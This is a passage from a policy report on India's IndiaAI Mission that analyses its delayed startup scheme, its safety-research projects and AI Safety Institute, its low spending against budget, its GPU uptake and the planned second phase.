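The scheme started late. In March 2024 the chief executive of MeitY Startup Hub, the ministry's support body for startups, expected it to be running within the coming financial year, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Mission gets Rs 2,000 Crore Fr Start-Ups*. Nine months later MeitY was still consulting on the design. It planned to support companies at three stages: pre-seed, when a company has little more than an idea; seed, when it is building a first product; and growth, when it is expanding.

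MeitY then set a target of supporting 100 startups and five industry-led projects in 2025–26. The committee did not report how many received support, or whether the scheme had paid out anything. Payments by the end of December 2025 cannot have exceeded about 14% of the scheme's allocation, because the Mission had spent only roughly ₹276 crore in total. The true share must be much smaller, since that total also covered computing, fellowships and labs.

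Some startups have received other help from the Mission. Those building foundation models can get up to 25% of their computing costs covered through a mix of grants and equity, according to PIB. This does little for the much larger number of companies that want to build products on existing models, and a general startup scheme would be most useful to them.

PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Startup India Fund of Funds 2.0 to Mobilize Venture Capital* describes a separate ₹10,000 crore government fund for startups. A "fund of funds" puts money into venture capital funds, which then choose the companies. Deep tech is one of its priorities, so an AI startup might benefit, but that investment would not count towards the Mission's 1,050. The overlap may be one reason the Mission's own scheme has seemed less urgent.

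### Safety tools and the AI Safety Institute

The Safe & Trusted AI pillar funds research and tools. It can publish a checklist or pay for an auditing tool, but it is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. Legal duties come from outside the Mission, from laws such as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. MeitY's delayed consultation paper on AI regulation is also separate from it.

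MeitY chose the first eight projects by December 2024, nearly all led by universities. IIT Jodhpur is working on "machine unlearning", making a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. IIT Roorkee is generating artificial data to correct biased datasets, and the National Institute of Technology Raipur is trying to reduce bias in healthcare systems. CivicDataLab, a non-profit that the ministry lists as "Civic Data Labs", is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with the people they affect.

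Another project, run by IIIT Delhi with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, is developing tools to measure whether a model treats groups of people fairly. The Centre, a government standards body, has already published a method for rating fairness. An assessor judges how much risk of bias a system carries, sets acceptable limits, and then tests the system against them. Better tools would make the test easier to run, but the standard is voluntary, so no one would have to use it.

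Judging by their titles, the eight projects are mostly about bias, privacy and transparency. None clearly tests whether an advanced model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or whether it would resist human control. That was reasonable in 2024, when India had few frontier models of its own, but it is a notable gap now that the Mission is supporting a trillion-parameter model meant for cybersecurity and work on biomolecules.

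By July 2026 the number of selected projects had risen to 13, according to EconoTimes. The ministry aims for 25 tools and frameworks, and it planned to have eight tools by March 2026. The number of selected projects doesn't show how many tools are finished, and the committee's reports don't give the number ready for use.

The pillar also includes plans for an AI Safety Institute with a "hub and spoke" structure, in which a central body coordinates work by organisations around the country. The institute would do basic research on AI safety and work with similar institutes abroad on common standards. When the parliamentary committee asked about its status, MeitY explained why India needed an institute and what it would do, but gave no opening date, staff numbers or publications. In late July 2026 Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the institute was still "being established".

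The pillar's ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million at the 2024 exchange rate) comes to ₹82 lakh per tool if divided among 25 tools, with nothing left for the institute. At the 2024 price of ₹50 lakh each, the whole sum would buy about 41 H100s and leave no money for staff. It could support a few dozen small university projects, or perhaps a modest team of researchers for several years, but is unlikely to cover both. An institute that tests frontier models seriously would need a separate budget or a large amount of free computing from the Mission's pool.

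The table sets the main targets for the five pillars against the latest results.

| Pillar | Target for the whole Mission | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | A national platform | 13,970 datasets and 329 models (August 2026) |
| Datasets | Curation units in 50 ministries and departments | No figure in the committee's report (March 2026) |
| Applications | 25 applied projects | 20 deployed solutions (August 2026) |
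| FutureSkills | 13,500 students and researchers | 686 fellowships (July 2026) |
| FutureSkills | 570 labs | 27 established, 543 more approved (July 2026) |
| Startup Financing | 1,050 startups | No figure in the committee's report (March 2026) |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 25 tools and frameworks | 13 projects selected; no figure for finished tools (July 2026) |
| Safe & Trusted AI | An AI Safety Institute | "Being established" (July 2026) |

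## Spending, GPU use and the planned second phase, 2025 to December 2026

By 31 December 2025, almost 22 months after the Cabinet approved the five-year Mission, it had spent ₹276.10 crore, or 2.7% of its outlay. The table gives the yearly figures, in ₹ crore, that MeitY submitted to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology for its March 2026 report.

| Financial year | Requested | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual | Actual as share of budget estimate |
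|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 | 3.5% |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December) | 12.8% |
| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – | – |

The finance ministry cut the Mission's budget at revision in both 2024–25 and 2025–26. The Mission spent 11% of its revised budget in 2024–25 and 32% in the first nine months of 2025–26. By comparison, MeitY as a whole had spent 64% of its revised budget by the end of December 2025, and its semiconductor programme, which depends on complicated legal agreements with chip companies, had spent 67%.

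To use its full ₹800 crore, the Mission would have had to spend ₹543 crore between January and March 2026, or about ₹181 crore a month. That is six times its monthly average for the previous nine months. Spending probably rose, partly because MeitY held the India AI Impact Summit in February, but a sixfold increase seems very unlikely.

Some of the money in the "actual" column may not have reached its final users, because MeitY's accounts seem to count a grant as spent once the ministry releases it. On 3 February 2026, the bodies that MeitY funds still held ₹2,987 crore of that year's grants. The ministry did not break this sum down by scheme.

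### Why so little money went out

The Mission had little to pay for in its first year. MeitY published its GPU tender five months after the approval and opened the bids on 2 December 2024. It invited proposals for foundation models on 30 January 2025, two months before the financial year ended, and received 67 in about two weeks. The whole Mission had spent ₹10 crore by the end of January 2025, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2025-26)* (2025).

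MeitY was slow to admit the problem. In early 2025 it told the committee that it faced "no hurdle" in spending funds for its Digital India Programme, which then included the Mission, and expected to use about 95% of the programme's revised budget. That forecast was accurate for the rest of the programme, which reached 94%, but not for the Mission.

A year later the ministry explained that the Mission's early work had been setting up institutions, consulting stakeholders and writing guidelines, and that activity had sped up "in recent months". That explanation is fair for 2024–25 but weaker for 2025–26, when the Mission already had agreed GPU prices, a data platform and its first model builders. MeitY had asked for ₹2,000 crore that year because of the progress it saw, and the finance ministry had granted the full amount.

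Money reached the eight safety projects slowly, even though their budgets totalled only about ₹5.6 crore. By June 2025, at least six months after choosing them, MeitY had released roughly ₹54 lakh, a tenth of that. Both figures come from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2025). MeitY wrote that it had paid the first quarter's funds to all eight, but its list shows no payment to the fairness project at IIIT Delhi, because of delays with the institute's bank account. A company working on another project had received ₹5.5 lakh and spent ₹11.8 lakh. These sums are small for a ₹10,000 crore programme, but if larger grants go through similar steps, the delays help explain its overall spending.

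### The committee and the finance ministry

In March 2025 the committee wanted the Mission's allocation "fully utilised" and urged MeitY to adopt, without further delay, projects on deepfake detection, watermarking and red teaming (attacking an AI system deliberately to find its weaknesses). MeitY replied in June that it reviewed each scheme's spending regularly. The committee was not fully satisfied, and in August it asked what the review meetings had achieved. By December the Mission had spent about an eighth of its original budget for the year.

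The members were more pointed when they questioned officials on 24 February 2026. The chairperson, Nishikant Dubey, noted that the Mission's funding had halved and asked MeitY to explain its poor use of funds. Members also asked why the "promised 10,000 GPUs" were late. The government was saying that month that the pool had 38,000 GPUs, so the question makes more sense if many of those were still only offers from companies. MeitY's targets for 2025–26 also still included establishing 10,000 GPUs.

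The committee's written recommendations are less useful than its questions. It asked MeitY to explain the low spending, which the ministry had just done, and regretted that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to provide more money. In its recommendation on the Mission itself, the committee noted the 32% figure, then discussed India's low research spending (0.64% of GDP), the price of hardware, supply delays, and the power and water that data centres use. It ended by asking MeitY to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts. These concerns are real, but more consultation would not have fixed the programme, because its officials had blamed its slow start partly on consultations.

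MeitY told the committee that the finance ministry sets budgets based on past spending, existing commitments and the approved outlay. The Mission had a large outlay but a very poor spending record, and it got ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, half of what it asked for. That amount could still change, because MeitY can request more at the revised stage.

The Mission also seems to have become a lower priority for MeitY. When the committee asked which schemes it was prioritising in 2026–27, the ministry named electronics components, semiconductors, research and development, cyber security and the National Knowledge Network, but not the IndiaAI Mission.

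Even if the Mission had spent all ₹800 crore in 2025–26 and spends all ₹1,000 crore in 2026–27, its total by March 2027 would be ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay. To spend the rest, it would have to spend almost ₹4,300 crore in each of the two remaining years, and it is very unlikely to come close.

### Is the Mission just cheap?

The Mission's spending is low partly because it rents GPUs instead of buying them, and pays its share of the bill only as approved users use them. It may not pay a subsidy until the year after officials approve it. By early 2026 the government had approved over ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, about four times what the entire Mission had spent by December.

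But renting chips can't explain the low spending elsewhere in the Mission. Fellowships, labs and startup finance don't involve renting chips, and they are late too. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's report on AI lists allocations of about ₹3,837 crore for overheads and the pillars other than compute and foundation models. Even if the whole ₹276 crore had gone to these parts of the Mission, they would have spent only 7% of their allocation.

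A related defence is that the Mission can meet its targets for less than the Cabinet expected. This is plausible for some targets, since companies offered far more than 10,000 GPUs without the state buying any, and the applications pillar has 20 of its 25 projects. It is less convincing for targets that consist mostly of paying people, such as fellowships, because the cost of each one is fixed. The Mission has awarded 5% of its target number of fellowships.

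MeitY raised its targets for the skills pillar without increasing the pillar's allocation of ₹882.94 crore. In early 2025 it aimed to support 5,000 students and researchers and set up 200 labs. A year later the targets were 13,500 and 570. The ministry may have found that each place cost less than planned, but the timing was strange because the programme was struggling to reach the old target.

The GPU target also looks cheap partly because the GPUs are underused. The state pays no subsidy on a GPU that nobody rents, so low spending in this pillar is largely a result of low use.

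### Who is using the GPUs

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage the empanelled providers to sell computing to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The providers had asked for this, and officials agreed so that the companies could stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

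The best official measure of demand is the number of GPU hours granted. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reported in August 2026 that 237 projects had been granted 93.18 lakh hours, or about 9.3 million. MeitY had already given Parliament the same figures on 22 July.

These hours almost certainly leave out most of the foundation models. Both statements list the 20 model proposals separately from the 237 projects, and the hours are worth at most an eighth of the subsidies that the model builders hold.

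The 9.3 million GPU-hours that ordinary projects received are very little for a pool of 38,000 GPUs, which could supply them in just over ten days of continuous use. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for 16 days. That is generous for a university group but a small part of the pool's capacity.

The model builders use far more, though any figure is a guess. If the state pays 40% of the H100 price, their ₹1,058 crore in approved subsidies would support about 189 million GPU-hours. If it pays the full price, they would support about 76 million. The pool could supply 333 million GPU-hours in a year, so the builders' grants would take up between 23% and 57% of a year's capacity, though some probably run for longer than a year.

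These figures are all for hours granted. The number of hours used must be lower, since a team can win a grant months before its data and code are ready. MeitY could settle much of the argument by publishing the hours used each month, by type of chip.

Few Indian organisations train large models, and most companies that want AI can pay for access to an existing one. This is more likely to be the main obstacle than price, because the officials say L1 prices are much lower than prices elsewhere. The approval process may also keep out some researchers who would use the chips, as Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue. Because so much of the demand comes from a few model builders, a large block of GPUs can fall idle whenever one of them finishes training.

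Selling time on idle GPUs to foreign customers is sensible. But if those customers pay more than the L1 price, providers will prefer them, and Indian startups could later find no GPUs available when they need them. The government would need to give approved Indian users priority access.

### Buying five years at once

The next tender would address the providers' problem more directly by giving them a guaranteed customer. A second official told Business Standard that the state will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs from the winning bidders, then allocate it to startups and researchers as they apply.

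The round is also half the size of the one Vaishnaw promised in February, which was due within weeks. In July he was still saying that capacity would be added, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). By October the 10,000 GPUs were still in a bidding round. Another round may follow, but the original timetable was wrong by many months.

Newer GPUs could be worth ordering even though the existing ones lack users, particularly if a provider installs them as one large cluster. A trillion-parameter model needs such a cluster, and a scattered pool can't easily provide it. The official did not say that the tender requires a single cluster.

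The purchase could cost more than the compute pillar's whole allocation. If the state bought every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years, it would have 438 million GPU hours, costing about ₹5,037 crore at the average L1 price of ₹115 an hour. Users normally pay 60% of the price, so the final cost to the state would depend on how many hours they use.

| Share of hours used | Cost to the state (₹ crore) | Paid by users (₹ crore) | Net cost (₹ crore) |
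|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 5,037 | 3,022 | 2,015 |
| 50% | 5,037 | 1,511 | 3,526 |
| 0% | 5,037 | 0 | 5,037 |

The government had approved ₹1,275 crore in subsidies by October, which leaves the compute pillar about ₹3,288 crore. To stay within that, the Mission would need users for about 58% of the hours. This estimate is rough because the state may buy less than full-time use, and the newest chips will probably cost more than ₹115 an hour.

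The bill would average about ₹1,007 crore a year, slightly more than the Mission's entire budget for 2026–27. A five-year purchase that began in early 2027 would run until 2032, three years after the Mission is due to end, so MeitY would have to pay early or find money from a later programme.

Guaranteed purchases are a reasonable way to get companies to invest, and they would finally raise the Mission's spending. But they would shift the risk of idle GPUs from the companies to taxpayers. They would also make the spending figures less informative, because the Mission could spend thousands of crores on chips that nobody was using.

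### The second phase

The government announced a second phase of the Mission in January 2026 and promised it more money. In February it said this phase would focus on research and AI tools for small firms.

The small-firm tools are the more promising half, given the trouble with uptake. A company that uses AI to answer customers or check invoices needs inference every working day, whereas a model builder needs a great many GPUs for a few months and then far fewer. If the tools ran on the pool's chips, thousands of small users could give the providers the steady demand they lack. That is far from certain, because a small firm will choose whichever tool works best, and many of the best ones run on foreign companies' servers.

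MeitY's 2026–27 budget has no separate line for a second phase of the IndiaAI Mission, though it allots ₹1,000 crore to the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission. Money for the AI phase would therefore have to come from the existing Mission's budget, an extra grant during the year, or the 2027–28 budget. The Cabinet would also need to approve an outlay, and until it does, the promise of more money does not bind the government.

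Most of the ₹10,096 crore that remained under the first phase's approved ceiling at the end of 2025 had never been in a yearly budget, and unused grants lapse each March, so there is no unspent money to carry into the second phase. The Cabinet could leave the rest of the ceiling in place until March 2029 and run both phases together, or close the first phase early and add the balance to the second.

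The choice will affect how much of the new outlay is additional money. If the Cabinet approved ₹15,000 crore for a second phase and cancelled ₹8,000 crore of the first, for example, the net increase would be ₹7,000 crore. A larger outlay would not by itself lead to more spending, because slow preparation, rather than a lack of money, held up the first phase.
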